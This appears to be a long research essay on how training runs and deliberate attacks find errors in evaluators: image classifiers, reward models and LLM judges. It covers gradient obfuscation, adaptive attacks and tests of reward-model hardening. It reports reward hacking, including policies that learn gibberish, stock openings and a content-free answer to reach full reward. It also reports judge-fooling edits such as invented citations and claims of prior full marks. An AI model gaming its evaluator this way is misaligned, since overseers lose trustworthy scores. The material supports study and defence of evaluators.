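Let π(y) be the probability that a policy gives option y, and let θ be the policy's adjustable numbers, such as a chatbot's weights. The policy's average score is the sum of π(y)S(y) over all options. Training changes θ to raise this average. The scores don't depend on θ, so the gradient of the average is the sum of S(y)∇π(y). Since ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y), this equals

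the average of S(y) ∇log π(y) over options drawn from the policy.

This is the policy gradient. A training algorithm estimates it by drawing some answers, scoring them, and averaging the products. The algorithm never needs the gradient of S, so the evaluator can be a neural network, a test suite or a person.

Now suppose the policy draws images instead of answers, from a normal distribution centred on an image x with standard deviation σ, and x is the only thing that training can adjust. The logarithm of the density at y is −|y − x|²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to x is (y − x)/σ². If y = x + σδ, this is δ/σ, and the policy gradient becomes

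the average of S(x + σδ) δ/σ,

which is the quantity that Ilyas and colleagues estimated for their attack. Algorithms such as PPO add limits on how far each update can move the policy, but they start from the same gradient. A training run that sees only rewards can therefore climb towards an evaluator's errors in the way a score-only attacker does.

Since S = R + E, the policy gradient splits exactly into one part that raises the average true value of the answers and another that raises their average error, but the algorithm has access only to the sum.

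### What makes the search cheap or expensive

Suppose an answer can have any of 20 features, such as a heading or a confident opening, and each adds one point to its score. The base policy includes each feature half of the time. Best-of-n would need about a million draws on average to find an answer with all 20. Another search starts with one answer, changes one feature at a time, and keeps a change only if the score rises. It needs 21 scores to find an answer with all 20. With 21 draws, best-of-n returns an answer with about 14 features on average.

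If the evaluator gave a point only to answers with all 20 features, the score would stay the same after almost every change, and the step-by-step search could do little better than drawing answers at random. The same is true of the 10,000 equally likely answers if the other answers' scores give no clue to which one is overrated. A training run then has to draw that answer by luck, which takes 10,000 draws on average. The training update then makes the answer more likely to be drawn again, whereas best-of-n starts again from the same small probability.

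The number of dimensions matters less than one might expect. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used the estimator to train language models with billions of weights. In each round they made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to every weight, scored the copies' answers, and moved the original towards the copies that scored well. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 copies or more for networks with at most a few million weights. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the method raised one 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5%. The best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%, although the researchers tuned its settings separately and used one fixed set for their own method. Random changes to a trained model's weights must therefore improve its answers often enough for 30 copies to show which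 way to move them. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* normalizes the rewards in each round, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes a variant that replaces them with ranks. With ranks, as in best-of-n, an extreme score has no extra influence.

A searcher who knows how the evaluator works can also avoid many useless directions. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested their search on one classifier. It took 401 queries on average when the changed pixels were scattered at random and each moved up or down independently, but 73 when they formed a square and moved together within each colour channel. Image networks begin by applying small square filters, and a square patch of changed pixels completely covers more of these filters than scattered pixels do.

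A search needs more queries when scores are only pass or fail, because changing the input often leaves the score the same. When Ilyas and colleagues could see only the top label, they added random noise to the image many times and counted how often the wrong label came up. This count is a smoother score, but each count takes many queries, and the attack needed more than 200 times as many queries as the one with full scores.

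Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured a related problem in language models. Their training method adds noise to a model's weights in two opposite directions and compares how many problems in a batch each version solves. A tie gives no information. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved 47% of a set of school arithmetic problems, the two versions tied 40% of the time with batches of 4 problems and 12.5% of the time with batches of 32. Scoring each version by the probability it gave to the correct answer would avoid ties, but the trainer would have to see inside the model.

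A few more comparisons easily overcome ties like these, but ties are a much bigger obstacle when success is rare. If a model solves only 1 problem in 1,000, about 97% of comparisons on batches of 16 would end in a tie at zero. A training run faces the same difficulty when a pass-or-fail evaluator has a rare loophole, because the run gets no signal about the loophole until some answer happens to use it.

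A search can also fail because of how it is run. When Cho and Han used only two comparisons per update, accuracy fell towards zero if they rescaled the two results to a standard size, because a tiny difference then moved the weights as much as a large one. Without the rescaling, training did not collapse and usually improved the model. A developer who saw only the first run might wrongly conclude that there was nothing to find.

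Random variation in the scores also increases the number of scores a search needs. Suppose an edit raises a judge's score by 0.1 points on average, but the judge's scores for the same answer vary with a standard deviation of 1. The searcher would need to score each version about 800 times for the difference to be twice its standard error. A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, but a language model that writes out a verdict may not.

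### Searches against model judges and reward models

Recent experiments on evaluators of text show that a search may need few scores when the kinds of change to try are chosen in advance. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, attacked five language models that grade answers, using 25 rounds per attack. In each round, a helper model made one of eight kinds of edit, such as adding length, formatting or an emoji. The attack learned from the change in score which edits suited which answers, and kept the three best versions. More than 65% of attacks raised the score, typically by 1 to 2 points on a nine-point scale.

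Most of the gain came from the list of edits, which the researchers had compiled from earlier studies of judges' biases. In a test on machine-written research papers, the average score over the five judges was 6.46 before any edits, 7.52 after the full attack, and 7.36 when the attack chose edits at random. Repeatedly rewriting the paper for clarity raised the score to 7.10. The random version still used scores to keep the best results, and learning which edits to choose added only 0.16 points to it.

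Yang and colleagues describe the edits as preserving the answer's meaning, and a language model rated most of the edited answers more than 90% similar to the originals. If the edits did preserve meaning, nearly all of the gain in score was error. But one kind of edit adds an invented book citation and another may add a claim that previous evaluators gave the answer full marks, so the true value of some answers probably fell. Attacks that fooled one judge often failed with another.

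*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) describes a similar search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a flawed answer for two versions of a commercial judging service, keeping the errors and using only the returned scores. The search alone produced varying scores but no stable increase. But after the researchers added 2,000 characters of irrelevant text to the end, one version gave the answer about 8 out of 10 overall. This is only one answer, but it again suggests that knowing a weakness in advance can matter more than the search.

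Attackers can also learn a weakness that works on many prompts. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a policy to write answers that one reward model would score high and another would score low. In the experiment that took a third, larger model's scores as the true values, the policy fooled the first model on every test prompt. The attacker still used only scores, but it needed a second reward model's scores to tell overrated answers from good ones.

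### Where training differs from a score-only attack

Training runs usually have plenty of scores. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy only on a reward model's scores, and the policy learned to write nonsense that outscored good answers. Each training step scored 8 answers to each of 64 prompts, or 512 answers in total, so 23 steps use as many scores as the median image attack with full scores. Training and the image attacks differ instead in what they can change and what else their scores reward.

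An image attacker starts from a given picture and stays so close to it that the true value R doesn't change. The gradient of the score is then entirely the gradient of the error, and query counts for image attacks measure how fast a search finds errors when nothing else can raise the score. A chatbot in training has no reference answer to stay close to, so its score can also rise because its answers improve. Whether guarantees against small changes still help there is a separate question.

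In training, R changes as well. Suppose that 10 of the 20 features above improve an answer by 1 point each and the other 10 make it worse by half a point each, but the evaluator adds a point to the score for every feature. An answer that begins with five of each kind is worth 2.5, and one with all 20 is worth 5. The answer has improved even though the search has added every harmful feature. If each harmful feature instead makes the answer worse by 2 points, the same search takes it from −5 to −10. The search needs the same number of scores to find the evaluator's errors in both cases, so that number can't be used to predict whether training will do harm.

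Image attacks also usually start over for each picture, while a training run adjusts one set of weights for all prompts. If an evaluator overrates long answers on most prompts, almost every batch pushes the policy toward longer answers. An error that occurs on a single prompt affects the policy only when that prompt comes up, and updates for other prompts may undo the effect. Training should therefore find widely shared errors faster than isolated ones. The usual image attack differs from training in this respect, but an attacker like that of Bukharin and colleagues does not, because it is also one policy trained on many prompts.

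The two searches can also reach different options, since a policy can only learn from answers that it writes. If the base policy would write an overrated answer once in a billion times, a run with a million scores will almost certainly miss it, unless a series of other answers with rising scores leads the policy there. An attacker needs only one success, so the square search stops when it finds one, whereas in training an error has to become common before it has much effect on the average score.

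The way a search averages scores may also affect which errors it finds. Qiu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless they added another penalty, while their own method continued to produce reasonable behaviour. They attribute this to their method optimizing the average reward over many slightly different models, which they say is harder to exploit than a single model's reward. Averaging would help against an error that only a precise setting of the weights can exploit, but it should help much less against a bias towards long answers, because all the nearby models can write longer answers too.

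## What errors turn up by filtering ordinary data?

The searches described so far either write new options or alter existing ones. A researcher can also run many unaltered, ordinary inputs through an evaluator and keep those it gets wrong. If this search finds large errors, an optimizer that sees only ordinary inputs could encounter them too.

### Sifting photographs

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, filtered ordinary photographs to build ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered images that classifiers of the time got wrong. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, avoiding near-identical ones so that any mistake would be serious, such as classifying a Persian cat as a candle. They then downloaded photographs that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had tagged with matching names.

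To filter the photographs, the researchers ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ten crops of each one. They deleted a photograph if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. They then kept at most 15 examples of each confusion and picked out clear photographs by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the filter and 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated confusions. The researchers chose 80 of those, though they say they could have chosen hundreds more. They estimate that people label about 90% of the finished set correctly.

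If an evaluator errs on a share p of ordinary inputs, a researcher has to screen 1/p inputs on average to find one error, and about 3/p to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Those numbers are 100 and 299 at an error rate of 1%, and 1 million and about 3 million at an error rate of one in a million. The dragonfly filter kept about one photograph in nine, but some of those probably had wrong tags or barely showed the insect. The researchers downloaded about 1,000 photographs for each of the 80 they chose. ImageNet's own test set would have been too small, because the first filter would have left no photographs for some labels.

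Screening also requires a true value for every input. iNaturalist users had already named the animals in their photographs, but a developer who wanted to screen a million chatbot answers would have to pay people to judge them.

### Selecting on error without crafting anything

Filtering samples inputs without aiming for errors, as best-of-n does, but then selects the ones the evaluator gets wrong, as an attacker does. If a filter and best-of-n draw the same n options, they have the same chance of drawing a rare error, which is at most n times its base rate. The filter keeps the error whatever its score, while best-of-n returns it only if it scores highest.

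For this reason, many of the errors in ImageNet-A wouldn't mislead an optimizer. If the classifier's confidence is the score for the claim "this photograph shows a dragonfly", then a dragonfly photograph in the set has an R of 1 and an S of at most 0.15, so E is negative. Someone who collected dragonfly pictures by keeping the highest-scoring ones would miss this photograph but lose little. The photograph would do more harm if the classifier were also very confident in a wrong label, but the filter didn't require that.

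Hendrycks and colleagues built a second set, ImageNet-O, from the opposite kind of error. They started with photographs of things that fit none of ImageNet's 1,000 labels and kept 2,000 that a ResNet-50 nevertheless labeled with high confidence. For these photographs S is high and R is 0, so anyone who collected pictures by the classifier's confidence would collect some of them. The photographs also misled classifiers that weren't used to choose them. Using the confidence of DenseNet-121, a classifier with a different design, to separate them from ordinary photographs scored 16.1% on a measure where guessing scores about 16.7% and a perfect result is 100%. Several larger or newer classifiers did better, but the best scored only 24.8%.

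A search can also steer an image generator towards natural-looking pictures that a classifier gets wrong. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, gave a generator prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". An evolutionary algorithm altered 20 prompts per animal over eight generations, favouring those whose pictures a classifier most often got wrong. CLIP models, which match images to text, picked the correct animal from ten options in only 38% of the resulting pictures. This is an attack, even though nobody edited the pictures directly. Some of the mistakes may be the generator's, because the algorithm used a CLIP model's score to check that each picture still showed the right animal.

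### Does filtering exaggerate the weakness?

A filtered set contains only questions that the filtering model got wrong, so that model scores close to zero on it however good it is. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models in turn to remove the easy questions from four language test sets, then tested all the models on what was left. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the strongest model filtered the set, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%.

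Filtering also changed how models ranked, and the ranking depended on which model had done the filtering. Models built from the same pretrained network as the filter did especially badly. The questions left after filtering tended to be ones that human annotators disagreed on.

This last effect is a form of the optimizer's curse, because the filter selects every mismatch between model and label, including those where the label is wrong. Suppose 1% of a test set's labels are wrong, and the model gets 95% of the correctly labelled questions right and never agrees with a wrong label. The filter then keeps 4.95% of the questions because the model erred and 1% because the annotator did, so about one in six of the "errors" is spurious. If the model gets 99% right, about half are. The errors a filter finds therefore need more careful checking as the evaluator improves. For ImageNet-A, graduate students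 memorized the labels and checked the images over several months.

The main reply to the objection is that the images in ImageNet-A also fooled models that weren't used to select them. Ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on normal photographs with the same 200 labels, and they would score about the same on ImageNet-A if their errors were unrelated to those of the filtering models. Instead, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 2.17% and DenseNet-121 scored 2.16%. Images that fooled two models on all ten crops were evidently hard for the whole generation of models. The effect was weaker for models less similar to the filtering models, and DeiT-base, a transformer, scored 28.2%. Transfer was also less reliable in language. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a case in which questions that fooled the language model BERT didn't reliably fool the weaker GPT-1.

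Transfer shows that classifiers share these errors, but it doesn't measure how common the errors are. A classifier that scores 2% on ImageNet-A doesn't necessarily fail on 98% of the photographs people take.

### Shared cues

The errors most likely transfer between models because the models learned the same shortcuts from the same training photographs. After reviewing tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the classifiers relied too much on colour, texture and background. The classifiers associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. In pictures of a swimming alligator, the predicted label changed among "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

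Such associations are hard to remove by correcting individual mistakes. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the remaining 20%, where it still scored below 2%. A developer who trains a reward model on a few thousand corrected answers might likewise fix those answers without removing the association that caused the errors.

Explanations based on looking at the pictures can be wrong, though. CounterAnimal, a newer set of iNaturalist photographs, compares animals in their usual surroundings with the same animals elsewhere, such as polar bears on grass. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as a test for biases in CLIP that ImageNet hadn't revealed. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports masking out parts of the pictures to see which affected the models' answers. It found that the drop in accuracy previously attributed to background came largely from unusual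 viewpoints, differences in the animal's size in the picture, and confusion between similar species.

### How newer models score

ImageNet-A no longer defeats the best classifiers. The results for the newer models in this table come from *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026), which tested one of the early CLIP models, and *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced the PE-core models:

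| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.1% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 44.5% |
| PE-core B | 62.4% |
| SigLIP2-g-opt | 90.5% |
| PE-core G | 92.6% |

The top two scores are about equal to the estimated human score. PE-core G has 1.9 billion parameters in its image network and was trained on 5.4 billion captioned pictures. Those pictures came from public sources, as ImageNet-A's did, so they may include some of the test photographs.

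The smaller PE-core B scored 78.4% on ImageNet's standard test, 7 points below PE-core G, but it scored 30 points below PE-core G on ImageNet-A. Its input images had half the resolution, so model size may not explain the whole gap. The standard test gave little indication of how much the two models differ on hard photographs.

A new model can score well on an old filtered set and still have weaknesses the set doesn't test, because the photographs were chosen for the mistakes of a ResNet-50. According to *From What to How* (2025), CLIP models resist misleading visual cues better than simple classifiers do, but cope much worse with writing inside a picture and with ambiguous labels such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Older weaknesses can also persist in newer models. *Stranger Things* (2026) measured how much worse models recognize objects that appear without their usual neighbours.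 With an ordinary classifier trained on top of each network, the gap grew from 19.3 points for DINOv1 to 23.9 for DINOv3, a later network that learned from about 1.7 billion unlabelled images. Special training of the added classifier cut the gap to 6.0 points.

### How close the nearest error lies

Filtering shows how often ordinary inputs produce errors. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added random noise to photographs, counted how often the classifier then made a mistake, and related that frequency to how much an attacker has to change an input to cause an error.

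Treat an image as a point with one coordinate for each pixel value, and suppose the classifier's errors begin at a flat boundary a distance d away. The noise shifts every coordinate by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the shift that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is itself normal with standard deviation σ. A noisy copy therefore crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(x) is again the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x. Setting this equal to the error rate p and solving for d gives

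d = −σ Φ⁻¹(p).

If 1% of noisy copies are errors, the nearest error is 2.33σ away, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 coordinates, so random noise moves it by about σ√150,528, or 388σ. The nearest error is thus about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. In three dimensions, noise would move a point by only 1.7σ and there would be no such gap.

| Share of noisy copies that are errors | Distance to the nearest error |
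|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.28σ |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09σ |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ |

Errors that are ten million times rarer lie only 2.6 times farther away. Finding the error in the last row by trying random noisy copies takes a billion copies on average, but a searcher who knows the direction of the boundary needs only one step of 6σ. Random noise 388σ long typically moves only about 1σ in that direction.

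Real classifiers don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several neural networks. For each image, they found the noise level at which 1% of copies were errors, then used a gradient-based attack to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the prediction. For one ImageNet photograph, the classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies a miniature poodle when σ was 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. The noisy copies were about 31.4 away from the photograph. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

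Part of the connection holds for any classifier. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a share p < 1/2 of an image's noisy copies are errors, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A flat boundary keeps the errors as far away as the inequality allows. The inequality concerns the noisy copies, though, and the original image may be farther from any error. One classifier of handwritten digits, trained to resist small changes, became more resistant to them but no more accurate on noisy images. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) proves a similar limit for a simple artificial dataset, where moving the errors significantly farther away requires a much lower error rate.

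Small changes to a photograph don't necessarily expose the same errors as filtering. Ford and colleagues found that training on attacked images helped against noise and blur but cut accuracy on one dataset's most severe contrast changes from about 85% to 55%. In a comparison of many classifiers, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found almost no correlation (−0.05) between resistance to small attacks and resistance to the shift from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set. Jia and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on attacked images did worse on ImageNet-A than ordinary CLIP models, averaging 34%.

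The distance formula doesn't apply directly to written answers, because they can't shift by a small random amount in every coordinate. But a rare written answer can still be close to a typical one. In the earlier example of 20 features, only about one answer in a million has all 20, yet a typical answer is ten single changes away from having them all.

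## Do evaluators that pass fixed tests withstand attacks designed for them?

The best classifiers now do well on ImageNet-A, but good scores on a fixed set of photographs are weak evidence that a classifier will handle inputs chosen by someone who has studied it. Researchers call an attack adaptive if its designer knows how a defence works and targets it. Many defences against adversarial examples passed their makers' own tests but failed against adaptive attacks.

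### The record since 2017

In 2017, the security researchers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, each supposed to withstand an attacker who had the classifier's weights. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, which most such attacks follow. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

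Almost no defenders tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Even so, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences, chosen to illustrate different ideas, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most left the classifier no more robust than it would have been undefended. Their makers had often tested them with an attack that broke an older defence, without redesigning it for the new one. Defences for language models have also failed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve and found none robust. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the makers of most had reported success rates near zero.

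### How a defence hides its gradient

An attacker who has a classifier's weights usually searches for errors by following the gradient in many small steps. A defence can stop this search without removing any of the errors.

Suppose a classifier takes a single pixel with a value x between 0 and 1, computes the score 4x, and gives the wrong label if the score exceeds 2.2. An image with x = 0.52 has a score of 2.08 and gets the right label. The gradient of the score is 4, so an attacker increases x. At x = 0.56, the score is 2.24 and the label is wrong.

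The defender now rounds x to one decimal place before computing the score. At x = 0.52 the classifier receives 0.5 and the score is 2.0. Raising x to 0.53 doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and the attack stays at its starting point. The classifier would appear perfectly robust in a test that used only this attack. But at x = 0.56 the classifier receives 0.6, the score is 2.4, and the label is still wrong.

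The attacker can get around the rounding in several ways. They can apply it when computing the score but ignore it when computing the gradient, which is then 4 again. They can use scores alone and compare x = 0.48, which scores 2.0, with x = 0.56, which scores 2.4. They can also attack the original classifier and submit the resulting input to the defended one.

Several published defences worked much like this. Thermometer encoding replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, so that 0.66 became 1111110000 and tiny changes to the pixel usually left the row the same. Athalye and colleagues used the encoding to compute the classifier's answer but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient.

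Another defence resized each image at random and added a random border. The gradient for one size and position may be wrong for the next, so an attack based on a single draw can fail. The defence's designers tested attacks on a few fixed combinations of size and position and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws, and their attack worked. A third defence, PixelDefend, cleaned each image through a very long computation before classifying it. Gradients tend to vanish or explode over so many steps, but Athalye and colleagues got a usable gradient by approximating the cleaning step.

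The method k-Winners-Take-All hid the gradient on purpose. After each layer of the network, it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the score jumps from one plateau to another, while the gradient describes only the current plateau. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random changes to the image. (They describe this as a black-box attack, although their printed formula averages gradients.)

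In all of these cases, the attacker could change each pixel value by at most about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Defence | Accuracy under the makers' attacks | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and borders | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |

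Adversarial training trains a classifier to label attacked images correctly, using attacks generated during training. Used alone, it kept 47% accuracy against changes of the same size, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't refute its makers' claims. Adding thermometer encoding or k-Winners-Take-All therefore made it worse. The makers of thermometer encoding had trained their classifier against an attack that their own defence had weakened, so it learned to resist only weak attacks. Adversarial training is still the main defence that withstands adaptive attacks, but according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

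### Why the original tests missed it

Developers of defenses searched for errors, found few, and concluded that few existed. Their own results sometimes showed that the search had been too weak. For example, thermometer encoding's reported accuracy was 80% against an attacker with the model's weights, but only 67% against adversarial examples made on a different model. An attacker with the weights could have used those examples too, so the first attack can't have been as strong as possible.

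Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a hidden gradient. A single large step may work better than many small ones, or random guessing may find errors that the gradient misses. Allowing larger changes may not help the attacker. Unlimited changes may also fail on some images, although an attacker who can replace the whole image should always succeed.

A test can also fail because it covers only errors that look familiar. One detector that Tramèr and colleagues broke added noise to an image and checked whether the classifier's output shifted. The output shifted a lot for images from the standard attacks but not for ordinary photographs, so the detector's developers reported catching 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until the classifier's output matched its output for a real photograph with a different label. The detector caught 17% of these images, and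 none after the attack also took the noise into account. It had detected patterns typical of two or three attack methods, and a reward model that learns from a list of known exploits could have the same limitation.

### What a training run shares with an adaptive attacker

Hiding a gradient gives no protection against RLHF that uses only scores. RLHF is also adaptive in that it keeps updating the policy on the scores of the evaluator it faces, so the policy's answers come to depend on that evaluator's errors. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, call the policy an "adaptive adversary" for this reason. A benchmark for reward models contains pairs of answers collected without reference to the model under test, so it resembles the fixed attacks that many image defences withstood. Holding the pairs out of training prevents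 the reward model from memorizing them, but it doesn't make them resemble the answers that a policy will write after thousands of updates.

A training run, though, includes no step for studying the evaluator or inventing a new method when the old one stops working. According to Tramèr and colleagues, no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and nobody can automate adaptive attacks. People had to read the code, find the part that mattered and choose a new objective. RLHF maximizes the same score with the same algorithm until someone stops it. Developers may supply some of the missing adaptation if they change a stalled run's settings until its score rises again.

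### Is modest hardening enough?

A training run also spreads its scores over many prompts. Tamber and colleagues attacked reward models by editing a rejected answer, and their search could score 256 versions at each of 512 steps, or about 131,000 versions of one answer. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained policies for 200 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 102,000 scores in total, with only 16 answers to a prompt at each step. If RLHF is such a weak attack, a developer might only need to repair the reward model's most obvious errors.

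Bukharin and colleagues have the best evidence for this view. They added about 1,000 of their attacking policy's answers to the reward model's training data as examples of bad answers, retrained it, and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. When they used the hardened reward model for RLHF, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as it did with an ordinary reward model. This is a large practical gain, but the reward model had been trained against the attack that stopped working. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the final policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

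Tamber and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Training a reward model against word swaps chosen with its gradient cut the success of that attack from 95% to 68%. Swaps suggested by a separate language model, which need no access to the reward model's weights, still succeeded 97% of the time. Combining four kinds of hardening worked better, and an AI judge preferred the policies trained with the hardened reward model. With the weaker of two KL penalties, these policies won 46% of comparisons and lost 43%.

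Baldo and colleagues trained a policy on a reward model that had learned from psychologists' preferences between counselling replies. The policy's reward kept increasing, but its score on a separate counselling benchmark rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of its replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel run on short stories, nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic".

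The researchers then added about 15,000 pairs to the reward model's original 30,000, each with a rejected reply that showed at least one of the exploits they had found. When they trained a new policy on the repaired reward model, the counselling score again rose and then fell, and the exploits were mostly different from the first set. The repair may have been weaker than it looks, because every preferred reply in the new pairs had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model. This could have passed on some of the old model's other errors to the new one.

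In all three studies, accuracy on fixed pairs hardly changed, whatever happened under a search:

| Change to the reward model | Accuracy on fixed pairs | Result under a search |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of training on an attacker's answers (Bukharin and colleagues) | 83.3% to 84.0% | RLHF helped for 2–3 times as many steps |
| Four kinds of hardening combined (Tamber and colleagues) | 63.3% to 62.9% | Success of simple text edits fell from 93% to 63% |
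| Retraining on known exploits (Baldo and colleagues) | 78.5% to 78.6% | The next policy found mostly new exploits |

A developer who looked only at the middle column couldn't tell a useful repair from one that failed. The results in the last column are compatible if hardening removes the errors that a search finds first, so the search takes longer to find others. Modest hardening would then be enough for a short run but not for an indefinitely long one.

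Repairing the evaluator during training worked better than repairing it once. Baldo and colleagues' main method has a language model read 32 of the policy's recent answers every five steps, and the model can write a penalty for a new exploit. Another model checks every answer and subtracts half a point for each penalty that applies. The counselling score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, compared with 3.37 without penalties. The method can penalize only exploits that already appear in the policy's answers, and it depends on the second model to recognize them.

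Some repairs may also fix errors other than the ones that prompted them. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained one policy to exploit a frozen reward model and a separate "auditor" to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. An auditor trained in one domain helped to suppress exploits in others. But exploits also spread between domains. A policy trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic, although it was not rewarded for sycophancy.

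### A fair test of an evaluator

A fair test begins with a precise claim about who or what will search for the evaluator's errors. Athalye and colleagues ask defenders to state what the attacker knows and how far it may change an input. They regard a cap on the attacker's computing power as meaningless, because a real attacker can ignore it. A developer, however, controls the length of a training run, so "this reward model holds up for 200 steps of RLHF with this policy" is a useful claim. The claim no longer applies if the developer trains a stronger policy or trains for longer.

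The tester should design the attack after the evaluator is final and treat that attack like a test set. If the developer changes the evaluator in response, the old attack becomes a fixed test and the tester needs a new one. The search for an attack also needs enough tries, since Tamber and colleagues found that short searches made reward models look more robust than they were.

A tester should use several attacks and count an input as an error if any of them succeeds. If one attack fools a classifier on 40 of 100 images and another fools it on a different 40, accuracy is 60% under each attack alone but only 20% when the tester tries both on every image. At least one attack should use only the classifier's scores, in case its gradient is hidden.

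Developers should also test an evaluator meant for training by training a policy against it for at least as long as the planned run, with people or an independent evaluator judging the answers along the way. They should repeat this run after every repair. In experiments by Baldo and colleagues, the repaired reward model passed its accuracy test, and only training a new policy from the start revealed the new exploits.

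## On the same evaluator, does an attack or a training run find more?

In experiments where researchers ran both a deliberate attack and a training run, the attack didn't always find more of the evaluator's errors, even though an attacker can aim at those errors and can often submit inputs that no policy would write.

### A training run that beat an attack

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) studies three process reward models, which score each step of a written solution and not just the final answer. Two are Skywork models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. After each step, they estimate the chance that the solution will succeed, and the last estimate is the solution's score. The third, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, looks for the first mistake, so a solution gets the score of its worst step.

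The attack started with eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. It used the evaluator's gradient over 1,000 rounds to search for up to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that would raise the average score when added to every solution. Tiwari and colleagues then added the same tokens to eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 competition. The solutions didn't change, so any gain in score was an error by the evaluator.

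The training run used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the 2024 problems. The policy learned only from the evaluator's scores.

| Evaluator | Flawed solutions to 2025 problems | The same solutions with 100 added tokens | Score reached in training | Accuracy in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion | 0.305 | 0.924 | over 0.8 | 3–4% at best |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.320 | 0.377 | no run | no run |
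| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.245 | 1.0 | 0% |

The attack failed against the Qwen evaluator, but the training run raised the same evaluator's score to 1.0 within 100 steps. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step".

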